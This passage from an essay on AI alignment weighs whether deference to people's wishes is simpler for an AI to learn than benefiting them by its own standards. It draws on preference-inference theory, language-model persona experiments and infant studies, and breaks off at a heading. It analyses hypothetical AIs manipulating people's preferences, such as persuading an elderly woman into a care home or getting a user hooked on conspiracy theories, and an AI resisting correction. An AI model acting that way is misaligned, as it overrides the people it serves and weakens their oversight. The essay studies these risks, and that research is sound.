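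The comparison with memorizing isn't decisive, because researchers had worked for years on methods that prevent it. But there is other evidence that training does not pick networks at random. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), common ways of building and training networks strongly favour simple, compressible functions. This makes description length a better guide than counting, although the functions that are simple for a network may not have the shortest descriptions by a more general measure. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns against treating a network's bias as a stand-in for the universal measure of simplicity that theorists use. A small difference in bits, such as 50 versus 42 in the example, is therefore weak evidence about which goal training would find first.

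Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of the case for pointing. In a footnote to the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the difficulty of loading all human preferences into an AI "is bounded by" the difficulty of giving it a goal that points at humanity and at what people are trying to do. In the example, the 3,000-bit list is unnecessary if a 50-bit pointer will do.

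They don't think this makes the problem easy. Pointing only avoids the difficulty of dealing with so many preferences, and the AI would still need the right ideas of "humanity" and "trying to do". They think it matters more that the AI lets people correct it, and they mostly doubt that such a goal would survive once an AI began to modify itself. Their concession also compares pointing only with listing, so we can't conclude from it whether deference is simpler than benefiting people by one's own standards.

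### One part added to a simulation

In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, Kaj Sotala says he thinks pointing at someone's values is simple and natural. On his account, caring adds only one part to the ability to simulate others, so he infers that any intelligence able to live as a social animal and do what others ask has most of the machinery for caring. That would include an AI that follows instructions well. He grants that humans have complicated rules, shaped by the details of their evolution, about when caring gives way to envy or fear. But he thinks the motive itself is simple, partly because it appears so early in infants.

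A commenter who disagreed estimated how much information kindness takes. An adult brain might hold hundreds of terabytes, and if 0.01% of that concerned kindness, that would be about 10 gigabytes. The percentage is a guess. The estimate also seems to include much that Sotala would count as part of the simulation, such as knowing how people feel and what upsets them. A benefactor needs a lot of that knowledge to manipulate people too, so it isn't additional information that caring about them requires.

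Sotala himself raises the objection that human empathy may depend on shared brain structure. People probably model one another with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can easily cause pain. An AI with a very different structure would lack this shortcut. He answers that language models seem to simulate people fairly well without a human brain, and that some autistic people learn to understand others very well by building explicit models of them. These replies show that a mind can simulate others without the shortcut, but not that it would come to care about them, and the shortcut may matter most for caring.

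Another commenter thought the difficulty lay in the "extra component". The commenter argued that an AI familiar with people will also have a concept of "not killing everyone", so we could equally say it needs only one more component to value that. The commenter asked what this component is and whether it would still work in unfamiliar situations. Sotala replied that such specific concepts probably lack a description as short and natural as "simulate others' preferences". He admitted he did not know which combination of design and reward would produce the motive.

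The same commenter compared Sotala's motive with a wish to promote "human flourishing", which is close to own-standard beneficence. One way to create either motive would be to find the concept inside a trained AI and make the AI value it. The commenter thought this would work about equally well or badly for both. Another way would be to build on empathetic simulation, which might work for preferences but not for flourishing. The commenter understood this method less well but would trust it somewhat more if someone got it to work. So the commenter did not think deference was clearly harder to install.

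The added part must also specify whose wishes count. One reader argued that "existing humans" is harder to specify than "agents", so an AI with a simple form of altruism might care as much about insects as about people. Sotala worried that it might be easy to attach the motive to one person or a small group, whose wishes the AI would then impose on everyone else. Own-standard beneficence has the same problem, since a benefactor must also decide whose lives to improve.

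### What behaviour leaves open

In the example with eight options, what people chose was taken to be what they wanted. But people make mistakes, and a benefactor that wants to correct for these has to separate a person's wishes from her errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing her behaviour is not enough to separate them, even if the benefactor favours simple explanations.

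Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* represents what she wants, and the planner *p* turns it into behaviour, with whatever biases she has. Suppose Anna orders tea every morning. She may like tea and choose sensibly, or she may prefer coffee and reliably choose what she likes least. Or she may want nothing and order tea automatically. All three pairs predict the same behaviour, so observing her for longer won't show which is correct. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and even then any reward function fits her behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner.

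You might expect simplicity to rule out the odd explanations. But Armstrong and Mindermann found three that are about as short as any explanation of her behaviour can be:

- A planner that ignores rewards and just produces Anna's behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that takes the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Anna in fact does and 0 for anything else.
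- A planner that takes the smallest immediate reward, with those rewards made negative.

A short program can build each of these from Anna's behaviour. Every explanation has to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of it. A reasonable account of Anna is probably longer, because it has to record how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They also show that reversing both the planner and the rewards in the reasonable account produces another account of about the same length. A benefactor that accepted the reversed account would give Anna what she wants to avoid.

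A benefactor can make Anna healthier by its own standard without knowing which of her choices were mistakes. Some kinds of deference don't require that knowledge either. A benefactor that gives people what they choose, or stops when they refuse, can take Anna's behaviour at face value. Only a benefactor that tries to satisfy the wishes behind her behaviour has to separate those wishes from her errors.

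Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing information "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that humans must share some of these, because people often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational. The assumptions are therefore available, though nobody knows how many bits it would take to write them down. People also disagree about some of them, both across and within cultures.

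An AI trained on human writing may have already learned many of these assumptions. The paper notes that its result depends on the language in which we measure length. The reasonable account of Anna would be the shortest in a language that had a one-symbol name for it. The paper sets such languages aside as artificial, but a model trained on millions of descriptions of people's wishes and regrets may have something a little like one. It would still have to give those descriptions more weight than the odd explanations, which is itself a normative assumption, though perhaps a short one.

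Choices can mislead us about what people value even when people make no mistakes. Someone who works hard for money wants what it will buy, and a system that took money to be her final goal might make her rich but leave her no way to spend it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple example in which a standard method of learning rewards from human judgments treats means as ends, and even slight confusion between the two can lead to severe misalignment. People also care about many things that their actions never reveal. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls predicting these other values from a limited sample the "value generalization problem".

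### Wanting things that may not exist

A benefactor that knew what someone wanted might still be unable to tell what in the world would satisfy her. John Wentworth argues in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* that what people value depends on things in their own world models, such as trees, other people and happiness. People infer these things from what they see and hear, and may be wrong about them. They also want the things themselves, not merely the belief that they have them.

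His example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. She doesn't just want to think they are happy. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to her wish. A benefactor that used her world model could act on her wish but would share her mistakes, while one that used a more accurate model would find nothing that "ghosts" refers to. If the ghost she cared about were her grandmother's, the benefactor might help her tend the grave or tell her that ghosts aren't real, and "what she wants" doesn't specify which it should do.

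Wentworth also shows what can go wrong if the benefactor relies on people's reactions. In one example, an AI shows you pictures of possible worlds and asks you to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. You rank a world lower if you notice a mass grave in a news photograph, but most of the pictures don't show one. The AI might conclude that you object to genocides only when they get into the news.

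The problem may be solvable for some concepts. Wentworth thinks that even an alien would probably recognize trees as a pattern, because examining one tree tells you something about others. One reviewer suggested treating a person's world model as a starting point that she would revise as she learned more. A wish could then carry over into a better model, as long as that model refined the old one. This might help with a sick friend's mistaken ideas about her illness, but it is less clear how it would help with the ghosts.

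A benefactor who acts on its own standard doesn't need this translation, because the standard already uses its own concepts. But for people to welcome the results, the benefactor's idea of happiness would have to match theirs, which would require the translation again.

### What language models learn most easily

Researchers could measure the complexity of each disposition by training language models to have it. One method, prequential coding, estimates how much information a model had to learn. Researchers add up the bits the model needs to predict each new example before learning from it, then subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same examples. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the difference can serve as an upper bound on the description length of what the training added to the network.

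An experimenter could train copies of one model on two sets of conversations. In one set the helper would do what people ask, and in the other it would overrule them for their own good. The sets would need to match in length, topic and style. The 2026 experiments discussed below don't make this comparison, but several measure something close to it.

Two of them suggest that language models learn exaggerated deference quite easily. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on answers from one subject area, written in the voice of an evil, a sycophantic or a constantly fabricating character, then tested them on other subjects, including health and car maintenance. The sycophantic character, which agreed and deferred too much, carried over to the new subjects much more strongly than the evil one.

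*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports when such traits become available during a model's training. The researchers pushed the model's internal activity in a direction associated with each trait and measured how much its behaviour changed. After 210 billion of the 15 trillion training tokens (pieces of text), the push towards sycophancy already had a clear effect of about 16 points. The push towards evil then had an effect of about 3 points, which could easily have been due to chance, and it did not work consistently until nearly 3 trillion tokens.

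Neither result shows that deference is simpler than own-standard beneficence, because an evil character is not a well-meaning paternalist. Developers also usually train their models to avoid harmful answers, which may have made the evil character harder to teach in the first experiment. Sycophancy also differs from deference, since a sycophant tells you what you want to hear even when you want an honest opinion. But the results count against the idea that paying attention to other people's wishes is a late or unusual thing for a language model to learn.

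The design of *Story Imprinting* (2026) would suit the question better. The study trained AI assistants on 8,000 stories, half about one type of character and half about a rival type. Each type had a distinctive habit, and a second set of stories swapped the habits to check that the habits themselves didn't explain the results. When one type was helpful and the other dismissive, the assistant picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. If the rivals were a helper who defers and a helper who knows best, the same method could show which of them an assistant more readily takes after.

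How trainers describe a disposition also affects how well a model learns it. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), explanations of values generalize better than rules or demonstrations. "I am risk-averse" is more like a pointer because it describes a whole character, while "whenever X happens, I do Y" is more like an entry in a list because it covers a single situation. But a trait that takes a few words to state can still take a lot of text to teach. One of the models needed more than about two million tokens of training before it improved.

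Developers sometimes train both dispositions together. The traits in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) include both corrigibility and concern for human welfare "beyond narrow user obedience". A model could do well on that mixture by balancing the two, so its success wouldn't show which is easier to learn.

All such experiments need careful controls, including one for answer length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that were trained into bad behaviour and then seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Much of the apparent recovery came from differences in answer length. After correcting for length, the researchers found that the models again went through repeated cycles of bad and good behaviour. Deferential answers may well be shorter than paternalistic ones, which have to explain why the helper knows better, so a comparison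 without this control could end up measuring length.

A pointer also depends on how accurate the model's picture of people is. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training a language model to be an assistant tends to shift its answers to values surveys towards benevolence. In one family of models, this happened at four of the five sizes tested. The researchers could undo much of the shift without retraining the models. But if an AI's idea of what people want leaned the same way, a pointer to it would give people what somewhat kinder people would want.

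The number of bits needed to teach a disposition probably also varies from one model to another. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. Reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma favoured different values, and differences remained when the researchers trained their own versions on identical data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to partly predict how badly it would behave afterwards. Deference might therefore take fewer bits to teach than own-standard beneficence in one model and more in another, much as the lengths in the example depend on what the world model already contains.

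## Can a benefactor respect preferences that it is able to change?

A goal of giving someone "what this person wants" adjusts when her wishes change, which a written list can't do. But the benefactor may be the one who changes them. Suppose Rosa is eighty and wants to go on living in her own house. An AI assistant could help her do so by finding carers, ordering a stairlift and dealing with the garden, though problems would keep arising. Or it could talk her into wanting to move to a care home, where it could easily give her whatever she asks for. Both options would meet the goal of giving her what she wants.

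If the assistant's goal is to satisfy whatever wishes Rosa has at the time, persuasion is often the better plan. Suppose she rates each year out of ten. She gives a year at home a 6. She gives a year of persuasion a 2, because she still objects, and each later year in the care home a 9. Helping her stay at home gives the higher total over two years (12 to 11), but persuasion gives the higher total over three years (20 to 18) and over ten (83 to 60).

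Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a person can have either of two sets of preferences and a change is permanent. An AI that plans far enough ahead will change the person's preferences if she would then be more satisfied in the long run than she could be without the change. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The AI loses 100 points for showing him the first one, but seeing it changes his preferences so that he awards 100 points for each one after that, and the AI's total becomes positive with the third. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a measure of how well a system satisfies people's expressed preferences can't distinguish respecting those people from shaping what they want.

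The assistant could instead stick to the wishes Rosa had at the start. But if her friends moved to the care home and she wanted to join them, it would keep her in her house or talk her back into liking it. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original wish would make him a poet and keep him one even after he came to hate it.

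A deferential benefactor therefore has to distinguish the changes in preference it should follow from those it should not cause. If the assistant tells Rosa that her doctor is worried about another fall, it is informing her, even if she then decides to move. If it waits each evening until she is tired and lonely and then accurately describes the cheerful dinners at the care home, most people would call that manipulation.

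A benefactor that goes by its own standard does not need this line. In the economists' notation, it ranks outcomes by *S*, which does not depend on what Rosa wants. If it thinks the care home is better for her, getting her to agree may save an argument, but it doesn't raise the care home's score. The benefactor may well manipulate her, and that may be worse for her than anything a deferential benefactor would do, but its goal stays well defined. Even if manipulation is bad for people by its standard, it can use its own rough idea of manipulation, because that idea is part of the standard it is trying to meet.

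### A will without causes

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AIs modeled on the human brain safe, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that the ordinary idea of manipulation rests on a mistake about how people make decisions. He had hoped to give such an AI both a wish for people to feel good and something like human pride in respecting their preferences. He worries that the first motive would wear down the second by slowly changing what people prefer.

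When you watch someone drink coffee, you can't predict each movement of her hand, but you can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth, and you call that result what she wants. According to Byrnes, we then treat our inability to predict her as a property of hers, a will that causes things but has no causes itself. This is why explaining a person's choice can seem to take it away from her. If you learn that a hormone from your empty stomach made you want lunch, you may feel a little as if the hormone is controlling you.

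On this picture, an action is the result of manipulation if its source is somebody else's will. If the assistant falsely tells Rosa that her stairs are rotten and she moves out, we trace the move to the assistant. Empowerment means that a person's own uncaused will determines what happens, and corrigibility means something similar for the people in charge of an AI. These ideas seem simple because the picture behind them is simple. Whether people call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also tends to depend on whether they like it.

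A person's will has causes, and a benefactor that knows the person well can see them. An assistant that barely knows Rosa can tell her the facts and let her decide whether to move. But suppose it can predict her perfectly. She will move if it mentions her neighbour's fall first, stay if it mentions her roses first, and stay until the winter and then move if it says nothing. Since it knows which decision will follow from each choice it makes, it is hard to say what leaving the decision to her would mean. Byrnes compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where the question of respecting the rocks' preferences doesn't arise.

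The moon seems to follow you as you walk at night, but this illusion wouldn't stop you from calculating lunar trajectories, because the calculations don't use it. Byrnes considers whether an early AI might similarly share our intuitions about free will and do a lot of good before those intuitions caused trouble. But an AI that used an accurate model of Rosa would plan without them, and "don't manipulate her" has meaning only in terms of those intuitions. Humans who become skilled at changing other people's desires seldom conclude that they are manipulators, and think of themselves as inspiring leaders instead.

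Several readers thought that Byrnes had given up too much. Max Harms, who works on corrigibility, pointed out that engineers describe a system as controlling for something when it keeps pushing an error towards zero, which gives "wanting" a meaning that doesn't require an uncaused will. Another reader defined deception without mentioning free will, as one party saying false or half-true things and the other acting on the resulting false beliefs in a way that serves the speaker. Byrnes agreed that exact concepts may exist near the confused ones. The definition of deception seems to work for the lie about the stairs, but it helps much less with the evening conversations, in which the assistant says nothing false.

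A third reader suggested that persuasion is counsel when it is good for the person and manipulation when it is bad for her and good for the persuader. A benefactor with its own standard could apply this test easily. But the test would make a benefactor that is trying to defer rely on its own view of what is good for the person, so an assistant that thought the care home was good for Rosa could count any amount of persuasion as counsel.

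### What would she have wanted anyway?

The assistant could try not to cause any difference between Rosa's wishes and the ones she would have had if it had done nothing. Harms proposed penalizing such differences in 2024, as a stopgap. He recognized that the penalty would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy with someone who would be glad to have changed her mind. Byrnes thought the defect was worse, because plain facts also change what people want. Harms answered that he meant to protect only what people want for its own sake, so an AI could change your plan to visit a shop by telling you it was closed, but should not change how much you care about pigs by telling you harrowing stories about them. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection.

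Harms's distinction is harder to apply to Rosa. She may want to stay in her house for its own sake, or because she is afraid of losing her independence, and she may never have asked herself which it is. If it is fear, the assistant may tell her that residents come and go as they please, and she may change her mind. The comparison with what she would have wanted without the assistant also prevents it from protecting her. If pressure from her nephew would have led her to want to sell, helping her resist him counts as interference.

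Carroll and colleagues study formal rules of this type. They count an AI as influencing someone if it changes the probable course of her preferences compared with doing nothing. When they forbid all such influence, the best policy in most of their examples is to do nothing. They also try a looser rule, which allows influence if every version of the person that could result would prefer it to the AI's inaction. But Bob before his conversion and Bob after it disagree about conspiracy theories, so the AI must again do nothing in his case. Each of the eight rules they compare either rewards influence that people would not want or makes the AI too cautious to be much use.

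The assistant could also ask what Rosa would conclude if she had unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Persuasion would be counsel if it moved her towards those conclusions and manipulation if it moved her away from them. This is extrapolated volition again, and it would permit the philosophy lesson. Byrnes considers the idea worth pursuing but doubts that such thinking has a definite result, since a person with infinite time might go mad. He also suspects that an AI devoted to someone's eventual conclusions would resist correction by that person now, and he has no idea how to train a brain-like AI to have such an abstract goal.

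More information may not settle the matter either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that serving people's informed preferences deals with their mistakes but not with genuine changes in their values. Rosa might come to love the care home after six months there, or her new life at home after six months with a good carer, and she need not be mistaken about anything in either case.

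One reader of Byrnes's essay described a proposal that doesn't require a single right answer, and attributed it to the theory team at ARC, an AI safety research group. The assistant imagines one later Rosa for each action it might take, tells them all honestly what each action leads to, and takes an action only if they approve of it on the whole. If only one of ten possible actions turns Rosa against her house, the Rosa who is delighted with the care home is outvoted by the nine others. But the result depends on how we count actions. If nine of the ten were slightly different ways of talking her into moving, the vote would go the other way.

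### Options instead of wishes

Because people's wishes are so easy to change, some researchers want AI to protect what people are able to do, regardless of what they want. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that nearly every long-term goal requires things like health, wealth and knowledge, so an AI could help people pursue their goals without knowing what they are. He thinks an altruistic AI would try to increase other people's power over the future, using the same calculation a selfish AI would use to increase its own. If he is right, one form of respect for other people is almost as simple a disposition as selfishness.

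The formal measure of empowerment comes from a 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens later:

max over *p*(*A*) of *I*(*A*; *S′*)

Here *A* is a sequence of actions, *p*(*A*) is a way of choosing among them, and *S′* is the later state of the world. The mutual information *I* is the number of bits that knowing either *A* or *S′* reveals about the other. If Rosa can reliably bring about any of four living arrangements, her empowerment is 2 bits. If she ends up in the care home whatever she does, it is 0.

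This measure can't detect that the assistant has persuaded Rosa. She could still bring about any of the four arrangements, so her empowerment is still 2 bits, even though she would now never choose three of them. Recent experiments use a version that leaves out the maximum and depends instead on how the person tends to act. If Rosa always chooses the care home, this version falls to 0 bits, so it does detect the change. But it is also 0 if she has always been certain that she wants to stay in her house, so an AI that maximized it would prefer her to be undecided.

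Cannell accepts that an AI trying to empower people might find that manipulating them was the best way to do it, and he compares this to what happens between parents and children. Rosa would probably live longer in the care home, and people who live longer have more options. An assistant that manipulated her for this reason would be benefiting her by its own standard, which is how many options she has. People often want fewer options, for example when they marry or enter a convent.

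The tests so far have used very simple worlds. In one by Franzmeyer and colleagues, which Cannell describes, an assistant learned to open a door for a "leader" whose goals it did not know. The leader's reward lay at the end of a narrow tunnel. An assistant that planned far ahead got out of the way, but one that planned only a few steps ahead blocked the tunnel to keep the leader out of a place with few options.

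Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how helping one person affects another. They generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes into or out of the way. They trained one kind of assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's current goal and help with that. Depending on what the assistant could do, the empowering kind left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly moving assistant did in 27% to 56% of the worlds, and the goal-inferring kind did so in 49% to 96%.

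The difference was greatest when the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps. The goal-inferring assistant disempowered the bystander in 96% of the worlds, compared with 27% for the empowering assistant, perhaps because the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to empower both people equally. In 106 worlds where the original empowering assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one left the bystander better off than the original had in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less.

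Caring about options therefore seems safer for bystanders than caring about one person's current goal. But the simulated people in these experiments had fixed ways of making decisions and the assistants couldn't talk to them, so the experiments couldn't test for manipulation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticizes the usual measure of empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality, whether they can attain their goals, and how to combine the empowerment of several people. It proposes to measure instead how wide a range of possible goals a person can achieve. This measure would count Rosa's ability to live in her house as valuable even after the assistant had persuaded her not to live there.

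### Having no stake in the answer

The assistant could give Rosa the facts and be indifferent to what she decides. Byrnes thinks this matches people's intuitions quite well. The assistant may be able to stay indifferent even if it can predict her decision perfectly, as long as it doesn't use that prediction to choose what to say to her. But an assistant whose goal is to satisfy her future wishes can't be indifferent, because some wishes are easier to satisfy than others.

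Byrnes rejects the proposal because he wants AIs to explain new and surprising things to people, especially about the dangers of AI. He doesn't think anyone can do this well without caring whether the listener understands, and what people believe affects what they want. One reader suggested that the AI could try to make people understand the evidence and arguments without trying to affect their conclusion. The assistant would make sure that Rosa understood how likely another fall was, and if she then shrugged, it would not press her. This seems a good answer in Rosa's case, where only a few facts matter. It is less convincing when the AI has to choose which of thousands of true things to tell a person.

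People could also judge for themselves, case by case, which kinds of influence are acceptable. Byrnes considers an AI that learns which conversations people regard as good or bad, but he worries that it could gradually change those judgments too. One reader was more hopeful and imagined telling an AI to avoid whatever you would call manipulation and to report any doubtful cases. Another replied that if this AI also liked pink ponies, it would look for ways to steer you towards them without your objecting at the time, even if you would have objected to the whole plan had you heard it in advance. Christiano's ordinary helper has the same weakness, since a right to refuse protects Rosa only while she still wants to refuse.

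### Parts of one mind

John Wentworth, who wrote *The Pointers Problem*, replied to Byrnes that a simple definition of non-manipulation may exist even though nobody has found it. He argued that an intelligent mind probably splits problems into smaller ones and assigns them to different parts of itself. One part could often do its job faster by taking over another part and making it help. A mind whose parts did this all the time would never finish anything complicated, so any very capable mind must have some way of preventing it. Wentworth guessed that different minds would arrive at much the same method. He admitted the argument was "frustratingly non-constructive", since it doesn't supply the definition.

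Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, had already illustrated the idea with cakes. Someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake doesn't care if the oven melts afterwards. But while she is out buying cocoa, she does care about the oven, and about not breaking the eggs on her way to the shop, because buying the cocoa must not spoil her other subgoals. Chefs who share a restaurant kitchen must also leave the eggs where the others can find them and keep the counters clear for dishes that nobody has ordered yet. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI whose goals are all constrained in this way, with no final goal above them.

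Byrnes answered that human minds don't divide up like this. If you are drying a wool sweater to wear this evening, you remember why you want it dry, so you avoid methods that would shrink it. He thought this suggested only a plan for AI that many people already consider obvious, in which the AI keeps its supervisor's wishes in mind and drops any idea that would bother the supervisor. Wentworth objected that people often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes replied that they usually notice later and learn from it.

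Another reader thought Wentworth's argument did not depend on separate parts. A person may tie a string round her finger to remind herself to buy food, but she doesn't consider making herself vomit so that she will be hungrier later and buy more. It would be useful to know what keeps her plans for her future self within limits.

Even if Wentworth is right, this may not be the concept that deference needs. Harms objected that the chefs in the restaurant example cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and he saw no reason why such an AI would respect agents with other aims. Wentworth answered that the constraints might be much the same whatever the final goal. But within a single mind, replacing a difficult goal with an easier one is often right. If you want a dessert for tonight and the shop has no cocoa, you make a lemon cake, and no part of you has a complaint. When the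 assistant replaces Rosa's wish with an easier one in the same way, she does have a complaint, because her wish was not a step towards any goal of the assistant's.

### Longer or more fragile?

If one of the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare were right, specifying which one would add only 3 bits to the pointer. Since all eight have serious defects, a better rule probably has to describe which kinds of influence people accept. Abram Demski, another of Byrnes's readers, calls a change of mind legitimate if you would trust your later opinion over your present one, just as a novice would trust a grandmaster's choice of move without being able to predict it. Many people know that taking heroin would make them want more, but refuse it because they don't trust the opinion they would then have. Demski expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values. If he is right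 and the benefactor has to contain that account, the pointer loses much of its advantage over a written list.

The description of deference would stay short if it could instead refer to people's own idea of legitimate influence. But if Byrnes is right, that idea makes less sense the more accurately the benefactor understands people, so deference would be fragile even though it was simple to describe. Benefiting people by one's own standards does not have this weakness, because predicting Rosa better does not make a goal such as keeping her healthy any less clear.

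The problem is smaller for modest kinds of deference. An assistant that orders a stairlift because Rosa asked for one, and isn't planning for her future satisfaction, has little reason to change her mind. In the example with yearly ratings, an assistant that looked only two years ahead would have helped her stay at home. Planning less far ahead doesn't fully solve the problem, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, bring immediate rewards. Carroll and colleagues are still somewhat encouraged that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count. This is probably easier because most people are not very good at predicting or changing one another's minds.

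## When do children give others what those others want?

Young children are much worse than adults at reading other people's minds, but they start helping early. By about 14 months they fetch things that an adult is trying to reach, and psychologists can then track when they begin to base their help on what the other person wants. If deferring to others' preferences requires more mental machinery than sharing what one likes oneself, it should appear later. Kaj Sotala takes the early appearance of caring in infants as a sign that caring is simple.

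A toddler who gives you her own favourite food may just assume that you like it too. So we also need to know when children begin to refuse someone something for that person's own good if we want to compare respecting others' preferences with benefiting them by one's own standards.

### Crackers and broccoli

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested 81 infants aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months in California. Each child tasted Goldfish crackers and raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods. For half the children she looked delighted by the crackers and disgusted by the broccoli, and for the other half she reversed her reactions. Then she held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" She didn't indicate which food she meant, so the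 child had to work it out from her earlier reactions.

The table counts only the children who gave her something, and shows how many of them chose the food she had liked.

| Age | She liked crackers | She liked broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 13 of 18 (72%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| 18 months | 22 of 29 (76%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |

Among the infants who gave the adult food, the 14-month-olds mostly gave crackers regardless of which food she had liked, while the older infants usually gave her the one she had liked, even if it was broccoli. But 68% of the 14-month-olds and 30% of the older infants gave her nothing, so the younger group's failure to follow her preference comes from only eight infants. The 14-month-olds who gave nothing may have noticed more than they showed, since refusals were more common when the adult liked broccoli (81%) than when she liked crackers (54%). Repacholi and Gopnik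 suggest that some of these infants were perturbed that someone seemed to want broccoli and didn't know how to respond.

The evidence for the older infants' success is also weaker than it looks. When the adult liked broccoli, the ones among them younger than about 18 months and a week gave her the wrong food half the time, no better than chance. Those above that age were wrong only 8% of the time, or one mistake among about a dozen children.

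Some of the older infants held out a piece of food and then snatched it back. They did this only with crackers, and only when the adult liked crackers too. They seem to have understood that she wanted the cracker but been unwilling to give it up.

An 18-month-old might also pass the test without thinking about desires, by handing over whatever had made the adult smile, hoping to see her smile again. Repacholi and Gopnik doubt this, because the infants laughed at her disgust and found it more entertaining than her pleasure.

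### How well has the finding held up?

The result for infants under 18 months has held up fairly well. Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, gave the same kind of test to two groups of infants aged 14 to 17 months, always with an adult who liked the food the infant disliked. In one group of 55, 15 infants gave her the food she liked, 34 gave the other food and 6 gave nothing. In another group of 29, the numbers were 9, 18 and 2. Of the 76 infants who gave something, 24 (32%) gave her the food she liked. That is below chance but well above the original one in eight, so infants of this age tend to give their own favourite, but ignore other people's tastes less than the original figure suggests. Gopnik was an author of both papers, so this isn't a fully independent check.

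The success of the 18-month-olds has held up less well. In *Understanding others' preferences*, Kaminski, Stengelin and colleagues (2024) cite two later studies, from 2016 and 2018, that failed to reproduce it even though the children were older. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) also say the evidence on how toddlers understand helping and desire points to conflicting accounts. We therefore can't safely say that 18-month-olds can reliably give people what those people want. The ability is much more reliable by age three or four, at least in the Western countries where most of the studies took place.

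Psychologists also disagree about what a successful toddler has understood. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) describe a sceptical view that children under four have only "a sophisticated notion of objective desirability". On this view, a toddler can know to give this woman broccoli without understanding that she and the toddler feel differently about it. Against this, Proft et al. (2021) found that three-year-olds were better at saying what people want than what they believe, even when two people's desires conflicted. The dispute may not matter much for helping, because a toddler with either kind of understanding would give the broccoli to the woman who likes it.

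Infants may understand more about other people's preferences than they show when giving. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* measured where infants looked, without asking them to give anything, and found that 13-month-olds did not expect one person's preference to carry over to somebody else. If that is right, a 14-month-old who offers crackers to a broccoli lover may already have some idea that tastes differ but be unable to use it when choosing what to hand over.

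### Learning that tastes differ

One explanation of the change at around 18 months is that infants prefer simple theories of what people like. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas and colleagues (2014) applied a model that economists use to predict what shoppers will buy. The simplest theory is that everyone likes the same things, and it explains most of what an infant sees, since most people prefer pizza to lima beans. A theory that gives each person separate tastes is more complex, and is justified only once the infant has seen enough disagreement.

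People's reactions to food could help an infant judge whether everyone has the same favourite. Suppose she compares that theory with the theory that each person is equally likely to prefer crackers or broccoli, and that people's reactions mislead her one time in ten. If four people all seem to prefer crackers, that evidence is about five times as probable under the shared-favourite theory. If they split two and two, the evidence is nearly eight times as probable under the other theory.

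Doan and colleagues tested whether seeing more disagreement would make the change happen earlier. They took 40 infants who had failed the food test and showed half of them two adults with opposite tastes in toys. For example, one adult was delighted by dogs and disgusted by trucks, and the other was the reverse. These infants also met an adult who liked a food that the infants themselves disliked. The other 20 saw the same performances, but with everyone agreeing. Immediately after the training, 7 of the 20 infants in each group gave the experimenter what she liked. The next day, 15 of the 20 who had seen disagreement did so, compared with 7 in the other group.

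The infants might only have learned to hand over the opposite of whatever they liked. To check, Doan and colleagues gave another 20 infants the training with disagreement and then tested them with an adult who shared their tastes. Thirteen gave her the food they both liked, which suggests that most had not learned this rule, although 13 out of 20 could easily be chance. Nobody had predicted that the training would take a day to work. The researchers suggest that the infants needed one more example or a night's sleep, and they ask for a replication because the groups were small.

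If the result is right, an infant moves from projection to deference partly by seeing people disagree about what they like, and the age at which she does so depends on how much disagreement she sees. The experiment also suggests that many infants who give crackers don't object to other people having broccoli, since they change what they give once they learn that other people's tastes can differ from theirs.

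### Wanting it for yourself

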